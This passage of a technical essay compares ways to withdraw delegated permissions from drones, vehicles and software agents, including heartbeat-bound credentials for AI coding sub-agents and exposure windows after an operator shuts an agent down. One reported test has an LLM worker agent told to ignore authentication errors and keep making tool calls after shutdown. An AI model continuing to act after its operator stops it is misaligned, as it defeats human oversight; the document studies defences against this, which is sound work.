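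Online checks are disappearing. Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit certificate authority, turned off its online checking service on 6 August 2025. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gives privacy as the main reason, because each query told the authority which website a visitor was opening. The authority had stopped putting the service's address in new certificates more than 90 days earlier, so every certificate that relied on it had already expired. Google Trust Services postponed a similar removal to 1 May 2026 after customers asked for more time (*OCSP Support Update*, 2025).

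In a stricter form of online check, a website could fetch a recent signed status and send it with its certificate, and a mark in the certificate meant that browsers should refuse the site if the status was missing. Let's Encrypt reported that a very small percentage of its subscribers asked for that mark, and it began rejecting such requests in May 2025.

Pushed lists have become small enough to replace queries. Mozilla's *CRLite* describes Firefox as the first browser to check comprehensively for revoked certificates without revealing what its user is reading. According to Mozilla, Firefox stores all revocations locally and needs about 300 kilobytes of updates a day. Chrome's pushed list covered only about 1 per cent of revocations in 2025. Firefox stores its list as a filter, a compressed table that sometimes reports a valid certificate as revoked. Public logs record nearly every certificate,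 so Mozilla can find these errors in advance and correct them with further filters. In 2024 the starting file was 7 megabytes and covered 8.7 million revoked certificates and 903 million valid ones.

Certificate lifetimes are also getting shorter. In August 2025 the maximum was 398 days. The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, reduced it to 200 days in March 2026. The maximum will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. Let's Encrypt planned to offer 45-day certificates from May 2026, according to de Wet's *45-day certificates from May, says Let's Encrypt after dismantling OCSP*.

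The web's experience is good evidence for storing the list where the check takes place rather than relying on a query at the moment of use. It is less useful for deciding how to deliver the list, because a browser is online whenever it opens a website and can fetch an update within hours, while drone 4 may be out of contact for as long as its permission lasts.

### Signals between connected services

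Software agents in data centres usually have good links, so pushed notices can work well for them. In September 2025, the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity, approved its Shared Signals Framework as a final specification, along with two sets of event types. One set, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, includes events for when a session ends, credentials change or a device no longer meets security rules.

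To receive notice of early withdrawals, a service sets up a stream with the system that manages identities. When an operator ends an agent's session, that system signs a short message naming the session and the event. It can send the message to the service directly, or the service can collect it at intervals. Either way, the service acknowledges each message, and the sender can resend any that aren't acknowledged. The service can also request a test message to confirm that the stream still works.

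The operator of the coding assistant with 50 sub-agents could send one event for each sub-agent's session to the service that stores the code. The service could then refuse their commits within seconds, even though their tokens had most of an hour left. The acknowledgement confirms only that the event arrived, and the service's own rules determine what it does next. If the stream fails, the service keeps accepting valid tokens, so the tokens still need short lifetimes.

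### An army system with two lists

*Secure Command, Control and Communications Systems (C3) for Army UxVs* (Rebolo, Grilo and Ribeiro, 2025) describes a system for controlling commercial unmanned vehicles, built with support from the Portuguese Army. An offline certificate authority signs a certificate for each machine's identity, and the tactical commander signs separate credentials for its authority. Each credential lets one machine send certain kinds of message to another between two stated times.

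The system has a separate list for each. To evict a captured vehicle, the commander asks the authority to revoke its certificate and broadcasts the new list of revoked certificates. To close one control link, the commander signs and broadcasts a new list of revoked credentials, and both machines stay in the network. On receiving either list, a machine:

1. Verifies the signature, which must be the authority's for certificates and the commander's for credentials.
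2. Confirms that the list itself has not expired.
3. Confirms that it is newer than the stored list.
4. Replaces the stored list and rebroadcasts the new one.
5. Closes any open session that the list covers.

Because machines replace the old list instead of adding to it, each new list must repeat every entry that still matters. A machine also needs an unexpired list before it will accept a credential for a new connection, so a vehicle that has been out of contact for too long can't open new connections, even to an honest partner. Browsers make the opposite choice, but this one is sensible for machines that an enemy may try to isolate.

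The prototype ran on four Windows computers, one of which stood in for the vehicle. Rebolo and colleagues tested it over Wi-Fi, then with tactical radios on the link between the commander and the ground station. The link from the ground station to the vehicle stayed on Wi-Fi. The radios carried up to about 5 kilobits per second, and a message's round trip took 0.84 to 0.97 seconds.

In seven runs of each test, the commander took control from one ground station and gave it to another. This took 275 to 304 milliseconds over Wi-Fi and 1.20 to 1.82 seconds with the radios. The results are ranges because the withdrawal and the new connection could overlap. The lower figure is the longer of the two average times, and the upper figure is their sum. The connection times reported separately, 275 milliseconds and 1.19 seconds, nearly match the lower figures, so the connection was the longer step and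 the withdrawal must have averaged about 30 milliseconds over Wi-Fi and 0.6 seconds with the radios. These times exclude the operator's reaction time.

These are useful measurements of a withdrawal over a slow but working link. All four computers stayed in contact, and the average message loss over the radios was at most 1.3 per cent. The tests did not cover a vehicle that was out of range during the broadcast. Rebolo and colleagues claim only that rebroadcasting makes it more likely that every machine receives the latest list, and they call for larger tests with real vehicles.

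### A drone scheme with a numbered broadcast

*Quantum-Resilient, PUF-Based, and Anonymity-Preserving Authentication and Key Agreement Scheme for UAV Networks* uses its signed, numbered broadcasts only to exclude drones, one at a time. Each receiver verifies the message, adds the excluded drone to its own list and refuses that drone's later attempts to connect.

The steps leave several things for a designer to add. A receiver does not compare the epoch number with the last one it saw, so it would not notice a missed message, and it does not pass the message on. It refuses new connections from the excluded drone but, unlike the army system, does not close existing ones. The steps also do not include a way to match the excluded drone's pseudonym, which changes every session, with its listed identity. A receiver could compute the pseudonyms that the listed drone would use next and compare them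 with the one it receives.

Encrypting withdrawals with the fleet's group key can also cause honest drones to discard them when links are poor. The ground station changes the key from time to time and gives the new one only to drones that remain in the fleet. A drone that missed the change could not decrypt the next withdrawal and would discard it, even though the signature was valid. Unless the contents are secret, it is safer to sign withdrawals and send them unencrypted.

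The evidence for the scheme covers how drones connect, but not how permissions are withdrawn. ProVerif, an automated protocol checker, confirmed in a simplified model that two secrets stay secret and that an attacker cannot impersonate a drone to the ground station. The connection needs 13,696 bits and about 9.2 milliseconds of computing, a time based partly on published timings and partly on estimates.

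The two designs can at least be compared by size. An army-style list with seven entries would take roughly 300 bytes, or half a second to send at 5 kilobits per second. One withdrawal in the drone scheme takes about 2,500 bytes, nearly all of them for the quantum-resistant signature, or four seconds at the same rate. In poor conditions, two drones may be in contact so briefly that the extra time matters.

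### Carrying messages between drones

Rebroadcasting a withdrawal once, on arrival, reaches only the drones in range at that moment, and on the bad day there may be none. Each drone therefore has to keep the notice and pass it on whenever it meets another drone. This is called store-and-forward networking. The Bundle Protocol, whose current version the IETF published in 2022, does this for networks without a continuous path from sender to receiver, including those in space. Each message carries a lifetime, after which relays may delete it. A notice withdrawing a permission that ends at 14:10 can expire once the clock margin after 14:10 has passed.

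If the operator knows the flight plans, the ground station can choose a route for the message. For example, if drone 6 is due to pass behind the ridge at 14:06, the station can give it the message to carry there. This uses little of the link's capacity, but the message is lost if drone 6 turns back. Alternatively, the station can give a copy to every drone, and each drone can pass a copy to every other drone it meets. This is called epidemic spreading because the message spreads like an infection. Its usual drawback is the traffic it creates, which hardly matters for one short list.

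When two drones meet, they first exchange fingerprints of their stored lists. If the fingerprints match, they send nothing more. Otherwise, each drone sends the entries that the other lacks. The receiver checks the issuer's signature on every new entry.

### How quickly everyone finds out

For the bad day, we assume that each pair of the eight nodes (the seven drones and the ground station) meets at random at the same average rate *b*, once every 20 minutes. We also assume that meetings are independent, that each lasts long enough to transfer the news, and that every node passes it on.

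If *k* of the 8 nodes know about the withdrawal, the news spreads when any of the *k*(8 − *k*) pairs of one informed and one uninformed node meets. The average wait for the next such meeting is 1/(*bk*(8 − *k*)).

| Nodes that know | Pairs that could spread it | Average wait for the next node |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2.86 minutes |
| 2 | 12 | 1.67 minutes |
| 3 | 15 | 1.33 minutes |
| 4 | 16 | 1.25 minutes |
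| 5 | 15 | 1.33 minutes |
| 6 | 12 | 1.67 minutes |
| 7 | 7 | 2.86 minutes |

The sum of the waits has a short formula. Write *H*(*n*) for 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*, so that *H*(7) is about 2.59. Since 1/(*k*(8 − *k*)) equals (1/*k* + 1/(8 − *k*))/8, the average time until everyone knows is

2*H*(7)/(8*b*) ≈ 13 minutes

If only the ground station delivers the news, it has to meet all seven drones itself. The average wait for the first is 1/(7*b*), for the second 1/(6*b*), and so on up to 1/*b* for the last. The total is

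*H*(7)/*b* ≈ 52 minutes

Relaying makes the process four times as fast, and it saves even more minutes when the process is slow. There is a 95 per cent chance that every agent knows within about 23 minutes with relaying, compared with about 98 minutes without it.

Only drone 4 needs to receive the withdrawal for the ridge to be cleared. With relaying, it receives the withdrawal after 7.4 minutes on average, compared with 20 minutes if it has to meet the station. If its permission has ten minutes left, relaying raises the chance that the withdrawal arrives before expiry from 39 to 74 per cent.

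Relays can also carry renewals, which makes short permissions practical on the bad day. If the station keeps signing renewals and the other drones carry them, drone 4 spends about 13 per cent of the day without authority under a 13-minute permission, down from about half without relays. Reducing that to 5 per cent takes a 17-minute permission, rather than the hour-long one needed without relays.

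A single captured drone that stays silent makes little difference. The other seven nodes need 14 minutes on average to inform each other, instead of 13. The assumption about random meetings matters much more. Drones that survey neighbouring sectors meet often, while those on opposite sides of a mountain may never meet. If two groups have no contact, news that starts in one never reaches the other. The 13-minute figure is therefore an estimate for planning the survey, and the helicopter pilot should still rely on the expiry time.

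### Combining what different drones know

Withdrawals can reach drones in different orders, and some will arrive twice. This causes no trouble if each drone keeps a set of withdrawals and only adds to it. Suppose drone 2 has recorded that the operator has withdrawn permission 31, and drone 5 has recorded that the fire service has excluded drone 3. When drones 2 and 5 meet, each adds the other's entry, and both end up with the same set. The result would be the same if they had met other drones first or exchanged the entries ten times.

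A drone can't add an old permission to a newer, narrower one, because that would restore what the operator had removed. Only the issuer can widen a drone's authority, which it does by signing a permission with a newer epoch number. Other drones can reduce that authority by passing on news of a withdrawal. A drone may take an action if its newest permission allows it and no withdrawal covers it.

To reverse a withdrawal, the issuer signs a new permission and leaves the withdrawal entry in place. If the issuer deleted the entry, a drone that hadn't heard about the deletion would bring it back at the next meeting. Demers and colleagues described the same problem in *Epidemic Algorithms for Replicated Database Maintenance* (1987). When one computer at Xerox deleted a database entry, other computers sent it their old copies and the entry reappeared. The remedy was to spread a record of the deletion,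 called a death certificate.

### A renewal that arrives after the withdrawal

Relaying can also deliver an old renewal after a newer withdrawal. Suppose drone 4 holds permission 31, which ends at 14:10. At 14:04 the ground station signs renewal 32, valid until 14:14, and gives it to drone 5 to carry. At 14:05 the fire service calls in the helicopter, and the station gives a withdrawal to drone 6. Drone 4 receives the withdrawal from drone 6 at 14:07 and the renewal from drone 5 at 14:09.

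If the withdrawal names only permission 31, drone 4 stops at 14:07 but starts again at 14:09, because renewal 32 has a valid signature, a higher epoch number and five minutes left. The drone is back in the helicopter's way until 14:14, even though nobody has attacked the system.

The withdrawal should instead have its own epoch number, 33, and cancel every permission for drone 4 with a lower number. Drone 4 stores 33 as its new minimum and rejects renewal 32 when it arrives. If drone 5 reaches drone 4 first, drone 4 accepts the renewal at 14:07 and drops it at 14:09. The result is the same in either order because drone 4 always keeps the highest number it has received. When the helicopter leaves, the station signs permission 34, and the survey can resume.

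A withdrawal worded "no photographs of the northern ridge", without a number, could cancel a permission it was not meant to cancel. If a slow relay delivered it at 14:40, it could cancel one that the operator had signed after the helicopter left.

### When two issuers disagree

Epoch numbers can order messages from one issuer, but not messages from different issuers. Suppose the ridge lies on the boundary between two fire districts, A and B, and the ground stations of both are allowed to issue permissions there. At 14:06 station B calls in its own helicopter and sends message B-9, which blocks all work on the ridge. At 14:08 station A, which has not heard about the helicopter, signs renewal A-40. The higher number doesn't make A's message newer or more important than B's.

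*Federated Computing as Code (FCaC) Sovereignty-Aware Systems by Design* (Fenoglio and Treleaven, 2026) deals with organisations that share computing work without a common authority. Each one signs capabilities that the others can verify locally, without a shared service. This check would confirm that A-40 and B-9 were both genuine, but the drones would still need a rule for choosing between them. If each drone followed whichever message reached it last, drone 2 might leave the ridge while drone 4 kept working there.

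Giving a block precedence is safer, whatever order the messages arrive in. Drone 4 records the highest message number it has received from each station. It works on the ridge only if a current permission allows it and neither station's latest message blocks it. Station A can't override station B's block by sending more renewals. Only station B can lift it, with a message numbered B-10 or higher.

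The block should last until station B lifts it, not expire after a few minutes. Unlike an expired permission, which stops the drone, an expired block would let it resume work while the helicopter was still there. The drawback is that work stays stopped if station B fails to lift the block or can't reach the drones.

A careless operator or an intruder at station B could also use this rule to stop the survey. The fixed policy file should therefore limit B's blocks to the shared area and give the incident commander a key that can lift them. It should also record which issuer may stop what. Fenoglio and Treleaven note that an auditor may ask who had stop authority, and the districts should settle this before take-off.

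### Why short permissions keep the list short

A drone can delete a withdrawal from its list once the permission it cancels would have expired anyway, plus a margin for clock error. The average length of the list is therefore at most the rate of withdrawals multiplied by the lifetime of a permission. If the operator withdraws each drone's permission every 200 minutes on average, the seven drones together produce one withdrawal about every 29 minutes. With ten-minute permissions, the list averages at most 0.35 entries and is usually empty. With permissions that last a 12-hour day, it could average 25.

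The same arithmetic applies to web certificates. If authorities kept revoking them at the same rate, shortening their maximum life from 398 days to 47 would cut revocation lists to about an eighth of their length.

Blocks and excluded identities stay on the list longer. The fire service can remove excluded identities sooner if it issues identity certificates each morning that last only until the fleet lands. A captured drone's entry can then come off the list that night, because its certificate will have expired and nobody will renew it.

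## Tying delegated permissions to a regular signal from the issuer

On a bad day for communications, a withdrawal takes more than seven minutes on average to reach drone 4, even when the other drones relay it. To avoid depending on that delivery, the issuer can send heartbeats at regular intervals and have every enforcement point block actions unless it has received one recently. The issuer can then stop the agents by no longer sending heartbeats, and a jammer or a ridge can't keep them working by blocking a stop message.

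A ten-minute permission already ends if nobody renews it. With heartbeats, the issuer sends a regular signal instead of reissuing each permission. Each permission can then last up to a day, as long as the signal continues, and one small signal can keep many permissions valid. This helps when an agent has delegated some of its authority to other agents, which may have delegated some of theirs in turn, because the operator may not know about all of them.

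Deochake applied the idea to software agents in Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials, a preprint from May 2026. In his coding example, the assistant is the parent, its 50 sub-agents are the children, and the service that stores the code is the enforcement point.

### Keys, heartbeats and proofs

The assistant starts with a private identity key. From it, the assistant computes a separate key for signing heartbeats, and another from which it derives a private key for each child. It also computes a value that ties the child to its parent:

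binding = H(parent's public heartbeat key, child's name)

H is a hash function. The child's credential contains its name, its public key and the binding. The service refuses every request unless it already holds the parent's public heartbeat key.

The assistant then signs a heartbeat every ten seconds. It divides the time of day by the interval to get an interval number, hashes that number with its public heartbeat key, and signs the result. (Deochake calls the interval number an "epoch", but it comes from the clock, unlike a permission's epoch number, which counts changes.) The whole message is about 168 bytes.

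When a sub-agent wants to commit code, the service sends it a random number. The sub-agent signs this together with the latest interval number and heartbeat signature, and returns its credential, the heartbeat and its own signature. The service then:

1. Compares the interval number with its own clock, and refuses a heartbeat that is too old.
2. Checks the parent's signature on the heartbeat.
3. Recomputes the binding and compares it with the one in the credential.
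4. Checks the child's signature.

None of this requires a message to a central authority, but the four checks don't establish that the parent issued the credential. Anyone who has heard a heartbeat could invent a child, generate a key pair for it, compute the binding from public values and pass all four. The service therefore also has to check a signature on the credential. In Deochake's version for OAuth 2.0, a widely used system of access tokens, the standard token check comes first and can verify this signature.

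The published age check also needs an addition. It refuses only heartbeats that are too old, whereas the version Deochake tested also refused heartbeats dated in the future. Implementers need both checks because a parent can also stop its children explicitly by sending a heartbeat with the largest possible interval number. A service that checked only for old heartbeats could treat this stop message as a heartbeat that never expires.

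### How long a stopped agent can continue

Deochake recommends an interval of ten seconds and a maximum age of 30. Suppose the assistant signs a heartbeat at 14:03:00 and the operator shuts it down a moment later. The service accepts heartbeats up to three intervals old, so it accepts this one during the intervals that begin at 14:03:00, 14:03:10, 14:03:20 and 14:03:30. It refuses the sub-agents from 14:03:40, which is 40 seconds after the shutdown. If the operator had acted at 14:03:09, just before the next heartbeat, the sub-agents would have had 31 seconds. A service whose clock is one second slow gives them one second more. The limit is therefore

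exposure window ≤ maximum age + interval + clock error = 30 + 10 + 1 = 41 seconds

The 41 seconds start when the operator shuts the assistant down, not when it begins to write faulty patches. If nobody notices the patches for an hour, the sub-agents can keep acting for an hour and 41 seconds. The proof was also done by hand, and Deochake leaves checking it by machine to future work.

### What the tests measured

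In tests of the protocol, sub-agents continued for 39.2 seconds against a limit of 40 seconds. With heartbeats every two seconds, they continued for 7.8 seconds against a limit of 8. All the benchmarks ran on one Apple workstation.

Deochake also tested five worker agents that used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to make continuous tool calls, and killed the agent directing them. With one-hour tokens, the workers made 175 more calls over 44.7 seconds and could have continued for most of an hour. At that rate, the tokens would have allowed about 14,000 calls. With heartbeats, the workers made 48 more calls over 11.9 seconds and then none, within the 20-second limit. They made about four calls a second in both cases, so the heartbeats changed only how long they continued.

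In another test, a worker agent was told to ignore authentication errors and carry on. When the only protection was guardrails in its own software, it made 20 calls after the shutdown. With heartbeats, all ten of its attempts failed. This is good evidence for putting the check outside the agent, but a service that refused expired tokens would have blocked the same calls.

Two results exceeded the stated limit of 8 seconds. The service first refused a grandchild after 8.16 seconds in one test, and took 9.04 seconds to refuse all 50 children in the other. Deochake counts both tests as passed and does not explain the excess. The test program may have checked at intervals and noticed the refusals late. Anyone who plans around the limit should still measure the delay on their own system and add a margin.

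The checks cost very little. Across five programming tasks they added 139 milliseconds to 19.6 seconds, or 0.71 per cent.

### Comparison with a 40-second token

Deochake reports a 90-fold reduction in the exposure window, from 3,600 seconds to 40, but this figure depends on using a one-hour token for comparison. Compared with the five-minute certificates he also considers, the reduction is 7.5-fold. There is no reduction compared with a 40-second token that is replaced every ten seconds.

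A heartbeat is in effect a 40-second lease. The child has to receive either a heartbeat or a new token in time, so the same outages stop the work with both methods. In the test with five workers, a 20-second token would have allowed at most about 80 further calls, so most of the improvement came from the short lifetime.

Heartbeats let a parent with 1,000 children sign one message every ten seconds instead of 1,000 tokens. This hardly matters in a data centre, where a signature takes about 0.05 milliseconds, but it matters on a slow radio link. At one kilobit per second, a 168-byte heartbeat takes 1.3 seconds to send. With an ML-DSA-44 signature, it would take more than 19 seconds, so the parent could not send one every ten seconds.

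Deochake suggests giving the OAuth token a long lifetime, such as 24 hours, because the heartbeat determines when access actually ends. But a service without the heartbeat check will accept a stopped agent for up to 24 hours, whereas an ordinary token would have expired after one hour. An operator should therefore lengthen the tokens only after every service that accepts them has the check.

### Grandchildren whose own parent is still running

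Suppose the coding assistant starts a coordinator, and the coordinator starts a tester. The operator shuts down the assistant, but the coordinator is still running and signing heartbeats. When the tester makes a request, the published check accepts it because the coordinator's heartbeat is fresh, so shutting down the assistant does not cut off the tester.

There are two ways to close this gap. One is for the service to require a recent heartbeat from every ancestor, so the tester has to show one from the assistant as well as one from the coordinator. When the assistant stops, the tester loses access within the usual 40 seconds, however deep the hierarchy is. Deochake probably means this method, because he writes that the number of signatures to check grows with depth. The drawback is that losing the link to any ancestor stops every agent below that ancestor.

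Alternatively, a coordinator can stop signing heartbeats when it no longer receives any from its own parent. The delays then add up, so with 40 seconds at each level, an agent three levels below the root could continue for two minutes after the root stops signing. This method also relies on the coordinator to stop signing, which is unwise if the operator suspects that the agents are compromised.

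Deochake tested a hierarchy of 49 agents: a root, three coordinators, 15 workers and 30 sub-workers. After he killed the root, the service refused all the others within the 20-second limit. The slowest refusals at the three lower levels came after 16.0, 16.0 and 15.4 seconds. If each level had waited for the one above to expire, each should have taken longer than the one above. The service may have checked the root's heartbeat for every agent, or the test program may have stopped all the heartbeats at once. Deochake doesn't say which in the preprint, so the test shows that a whole hierarchy can be stopped in time, but not that the published check can do it.

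*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026), a later paper on agents that replace and copy themselves, cites Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials as having established cascading revocation under certain assumptions about timing and keys, but does not independently test the result. It also cites work on why revocation needs a history of who authorised whom as well as a record of the current connections. If the coordinator moved the tester to another parent a minute before the shutdown, the current hierarchy would no longer show that the tester's authority came from the coding assistant.

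### Stopping one child and not the others

To stop a single child, the parent withholds heartbeats from it. But the same heartbeat works for all of a parent's children, so an excluded child can get it from a sibling or overhear it.

The method is unsuitable for a radio broadcast because if an enemy captured drone 3, it would still receive the ground station's heartbeats and its credential would stay valid. To prevent this, the ground station would have to encrypt the heartbeats with a key that drone 3 lacks, or include a list of excluded drones in each heartbeat. A list would also let the station narrow drone 4's authority without stopping the whole fleet.

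### Lost heartbeats and stored ones

Lost heartbeats have the same effect as a shutdown. With the recommended settings, a legitimate group of agents freezes after 40 seconds without a heartbeat, which Deochake calls unacceptable for critical work.

He simulated 100 children over 100 intervals and found that losing 10 per cent of heartbeats caused false denials in 0.15 per cent of attempts. A child that has been running for a while is refused only after missing four heartbeats in a row, and the chance of that is 0.1⁴, or 0.01 per cent. The higher figure probably comes from the start of the simulation, when a child that missed its first heartbeat had none to show. Including those cases raises the expected rate to 0.12 per cent, and the same calculation also comes close to his results for losses of 20 and 30 per cent.

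The simulation treats each message loss as independent, which is reasonable for occasional losses in a data centre, but Drone 4 loses every message for minutes at a time. On an ordinary day, when outages average 4 minutes, the recommended settings would stop the drone in up to 88 per cent of outages. Sending one heartbeat a minute with a maximum age of nine minutes would reduce that to 11 per cent, with an exposure window of ten minutes plus clock error. A ten-minute permission renewed every minute gives exactly the same figures.

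Deochake suggests sending heartbeats by two routes, allowing a longer grace period, or signing some heartbeats in advance and storing them with the sub-agents. Two independent routes reduce false denials without lengthening the exposure window. A longer grace period lengthens the window by the extra time allowed, and stored heartbeats lengthen it too. If the assistant has already signed heartbeats for the next three intervals when the operator shuts it down at 14:03:00, the last one is dated 14:03:30. The service will accept it until 14:04:10, so the sub-agents have 70 seconds instead of 40. Drone 4 would need nearly half an hour of stored heartbeats to keep operating for half an hour behind the ridge, and the operator would have to wait that long for it to stop.

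He nevertheless lists storage among the remedies that do not weaken safety, because the operator can still replace the heartbeat key. But replacing the key requires the operator to notify every service, and heartbeats were meant to avoid the problem of delivering such messages.

### A stolen parent key

Someone who steals the parent's heartbeat key can keep signing heartbeats after the operator has shut the parent down. The service will accept them until it receives notice that the key is no longer valid. Deochake acknowledges that his offline guarantee doesn't cover this case. He proposes keeping the key in secure hardware that won't release it.

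The hardware has to protect the identity key as well. The parent computes its heartbeat key and its children's private keys from it, and each child does the same with its own key. Under the published derivation, anyone who steals a parent's identity key and knows the names of the agents below it can compute all their keys. Because the parent also knows its children's private keys, a child's signature does not prove to an investigator that the child, rather than the parent, acted.

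As with the ground station's signing key, secure hardware doesn't stop an intruder who controls a running parent from requesting signatures, so the operator must be able to switch the parent off. In the wildfire fleet, the parent should therefore be the ground station, which the operator can reach, rather than a drone that might be behind a ridge.

### Secure hardware that disables itself

The problem is harder for connected cars because the car's own computer may be hostile. Cars broadcast signed messages about their speed, position and road conditions under changing pseudonyms. An authority has to silence a car that sends false reports. *Efficient and Timely Revocation of V2X Credentials* (Scopelliti, Baumann and colleagues, 2024) describes a design that keeps each car's keys in a secure component, where the main computer can't read them.

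The authority broadcasts signed heartbeats that contain the time and a list of the pseudonyms it is revoking. When the secure component receives a heartbeat, it checks its signature and age, moves its own time forward to match, and looks for its pseudonyms on the list. If it finds one, it refuses to sign anything more.

A hostile main computer can withhold these heartbeats. The component has no trusted clock, so its time stops advancing and everything it signs carries an old timestamp. Other cars discard messages older than a fixed window. With a 30-second window and a decision to revoke at 14:03:00, the hostile car can't sign anything dated later than 14:03:00, and its neighbours reject its messages once their own time passes 14:03:30. The neighbours' time may be up to 30 seconds behind, so in the worst case they accept its messages until 14:04:00, a delay of twice the window.

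The hostile car can't catch up later, because a component disables itself if it receives any message dated more than one window ahead of its own time. The authority can therefore remove a pseudonym from the list after one window, which keeps the heartbeats small. The list also lets the authority single out one car, which Deochake's broadcast heartbeats don't allow.

This design has stronger evidence behind it than most work on the subject. Scopelliti and colleagues used Tamarin, a tool that checks proofs about security protocols, to show that no receiver accepts a revoked car's messages once the receiver's own time is more than one window past the decision to revoke. If honest cars are never more than one window behind, they all stop accepting those messages within two windows of the decision. The researchers also simulated 400 vehicles, a tenth of them malicious, on a network that dropped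 40 per cent of heartbeats and delayed another 40 per cent. When attackers withheld the heartbeats that named them, revocation took a median of 32 seconds and no more than 40 seconds in 99 per cent of cases, within the limit of 60 seconds.

However, the design relies on other cars refusing outdated messages, and nobody else checks drone 4's photographs. If the drone's enforcement point had no clock and received no heartbeats behind the ridge, its time would not advance and it would permit photographs indefinitely. The camera would therefore need the version with a trusted clock, in which the component disables itself once the latest heartbeat is more than one window old.

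Recovery is also harder, because the authority has to restore a secure component that has disabled itself, whereas a child in Deochake's scheme resumes work with the next heartbeat. With a ten-minute window and 70 outages a day, the design would disable about six honest drones daily. Scopelliti and colleagues found no permanent loss of honest vehicles in their simulation, but the authority there issued a heartbeat every second and many still arrived. Before using the design on the wildfire fleet, an engineer should change it so that a missing heartbeat pauses the component instead of disabling it, and keep the permanent response for drones on the list.

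### Certificates that need a later code

An issuer can also hand over years of credentials at once and hold back a small secret needed to use them. Verheul, Hicks and Garcia proposed this for cars in their 2019 paper *IFAL* (Issue First Activate Later).

The authority assigns each certificate to a period and chooses a secret code for each period. It computes the public key in each certificate from the period's code and the public key of the car's secure hardware. To sign under the certificate, the car needs both the code and the private key inside the hardware. Before each period, the authority sends that period's code to every car in good standing. It revokes a car's permission to sign by no longer sending it codes.

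A code is 128 bits long. With its identifying details it fits into 28 letters and digits, so the authority can send it by text message or a mechanic can type it in. Verheul and colleagues tested a policy that divided five years of certificates into 90-day periods, for which the car would need about 21 codes. A desktop computer produced the 525,600 certificates in about nine seconds, and they took up 64 megabytes.

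The drawback is that a misbehaving car keeps working until its last activated period ends, which could take 90 days. Scopelliti and colleagues criticise activation codes for this delay. Sending codes early makes it longer, as storing heartbeats does. Suppose an unattended sensor works in 30-day periods and receives the next code three weeks before the new period starts. If the operator decides to revoke its permission just afterwards, the sensor can keep working for another 51 days.

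One broadcast can also deliver codes to many agents without giving an excluded agent its code. *ACPC* (Silva, 2023) arranges the codes in a binary tree, with one vehicle's code at the end of each branch. Anyone who has the value at a fork can compute all the codes beyond it, but no others. With eight vehicles and one excluded, the authority broadcasts three values, which cover four vehicles, two vehicles and one. The excluded vehicle can receive all three but can't compute its own code from them. As with short-lived permissions, the list of revoked certificates stays short.

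### Minutes, hours or weeks without contact

| Design | Longest time an agent can continue | After an unintended stop |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials | 40 seconds plus clock error, with recommended settings | Resumes with the next heartbeat |
| Vehicle self-revocation | 1 to 30 minutes, for windows of 30 seconds to 15 minutes | The authority must restore it |
| Activation codes | 90 days in the example, longer if codes arrive early | Resumes when the code arrives |

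Software agents that rarely lose contact for more than a few seconds can use Deochake's heartbeats with the recommended settings if the service also checks the credential's signature and every ancestor's heartbeat. For outages of a few minutes, the wildfire fleet needs the slower version, which protects the helicopter no better than a ten-minute permission but lets one broadcast renew all seven drones. Vehicle self-revocation also suits outages of minutes. It is most useful for excluding a captured drone, because the other drones can refuse its messages.

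If a maritime patrol aircraft is out of contact for a ten-hour shift, no heartbeat setting will both keep it working and let the operator stop it quickly. The operator could give it an activation code for each shift and accept that revoking its permissions may not take effect until the shift ends. Any action that the operator may need to stop sooner should require a live link.

Activation codes are the best of the three for a sensor that goes weeks without contact. At ten bits per second, a code with its identifying details takes about 17 seconds to send, compared with 32 minutes for an ML-DSA-44 signature. The code needs no signature, because a false code won't produce a key that matches the certificate. If the sensor also controls a valve, however, the operator should leave the valve out of the sensor's long-lived authority.

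## Dealing with actions already under way, and confirming that they have stopped

An expiry time limits when an agent may start an action, but it doesn't end an action that has already started. Suppose drone 4's permission ends at 14:10, and at 14:09:58 its enforcement point approves a 20-second descent. The drone will still be descending at 14:10:15. If the flight software has also sent the camera five commands to take photographs, the camera may carry out the last of them after 14:10 unless something checks the permission again.

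Effects outside the fleet can last much longer. Suppose a software agent in the fire service's office pays a supplier for batteries and hires a mapping company to produce a fire forecast every hour. Withdrawing the agent's permission doesn't bring the money back, and the forecasts keep coming until somebody cancels them. The fire service may also have to honour orders that the agent places after the withdrawal. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that withdrawal ends the agent's actual authority, but at common law a principal who has presented the agent as authorised remains bound to a third party who deals with the agent in good faith and without notice of the withdrawal. The fire service therefore has to notify the supplier as well as the agent.

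### The gap between the check and the effect

Suppose drone 4's flight software decides at 14:04:00 to drop a marker flare. The enforcement point approves the drop at 14:04:01, and the latch opens at 14:04:04. If a withdrawal of permission reaches the drone at 14:04:02, the drone could still keep the flare on board, but the system doesn't check for withdrawals after the approval. A check at the latch would detect the withdrawal in time. The last check should therefore be as close as possible to the irreversible effect, ideally in the same indivisible step.

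Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, calls the last point at which anything can prevent an effect the "effect frontier". It is easy to judge a withdrawal of permission complete without checking that far, as he found with Kafka, which stores streams of messages on servers called brokers. In his first model, a withdrawal counted as complete once every broker had applied it. He then paused a request that had already passed its check and let the withdrawal finish. The brokers correctly refused new requests, but when the paused request continued, Kafka still stored its message because it had no further check to pass.

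His remedy blocks new requests and reports the withdrawal as complete only after earlier requests have finished. It closed the gap for one kind of write in a test deployment of Kafka. He found a related problem in NATS, another messaging system, which can report that no messages are waiting while a program is still processing one it has received. An empty queue on drone 4 would also be weak evidence that the camera had finished.

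### Checking approval at the moment of effect

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), a preprint first published in July 2026 and since revised, proposes a rule for software agents called commit-time authorization. Under this rule, a service may apply an effect only if at least one complete justification for that exact effect is valid when the service applies it. A justification has up to five parts, and each can fail separately.

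| Part | What must be true | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | The approval is still in force | The owner has withdrawn it |
| Premises | The facts behind the approval still hold | Somebody has rewritten the approved script |
| Dependencies | Earlier steps have finished | A required review is incomplete |
| Binding | The request is exactly the approved one | It changes ticket 99 instead of ticket 42 |
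| Eligibility | The route to the effect is still open | A coordinator has cancelled that branch of the work |

All the parts of a permission check have to come from the same justification. Suppose someone gives approval 3 for version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket then moves to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for that version but later withdraws it. A service that checks each part separately finds a live grant from approval 3 and a current version number from approval 4, so it changes the ticket even though no live approval covers version 8.

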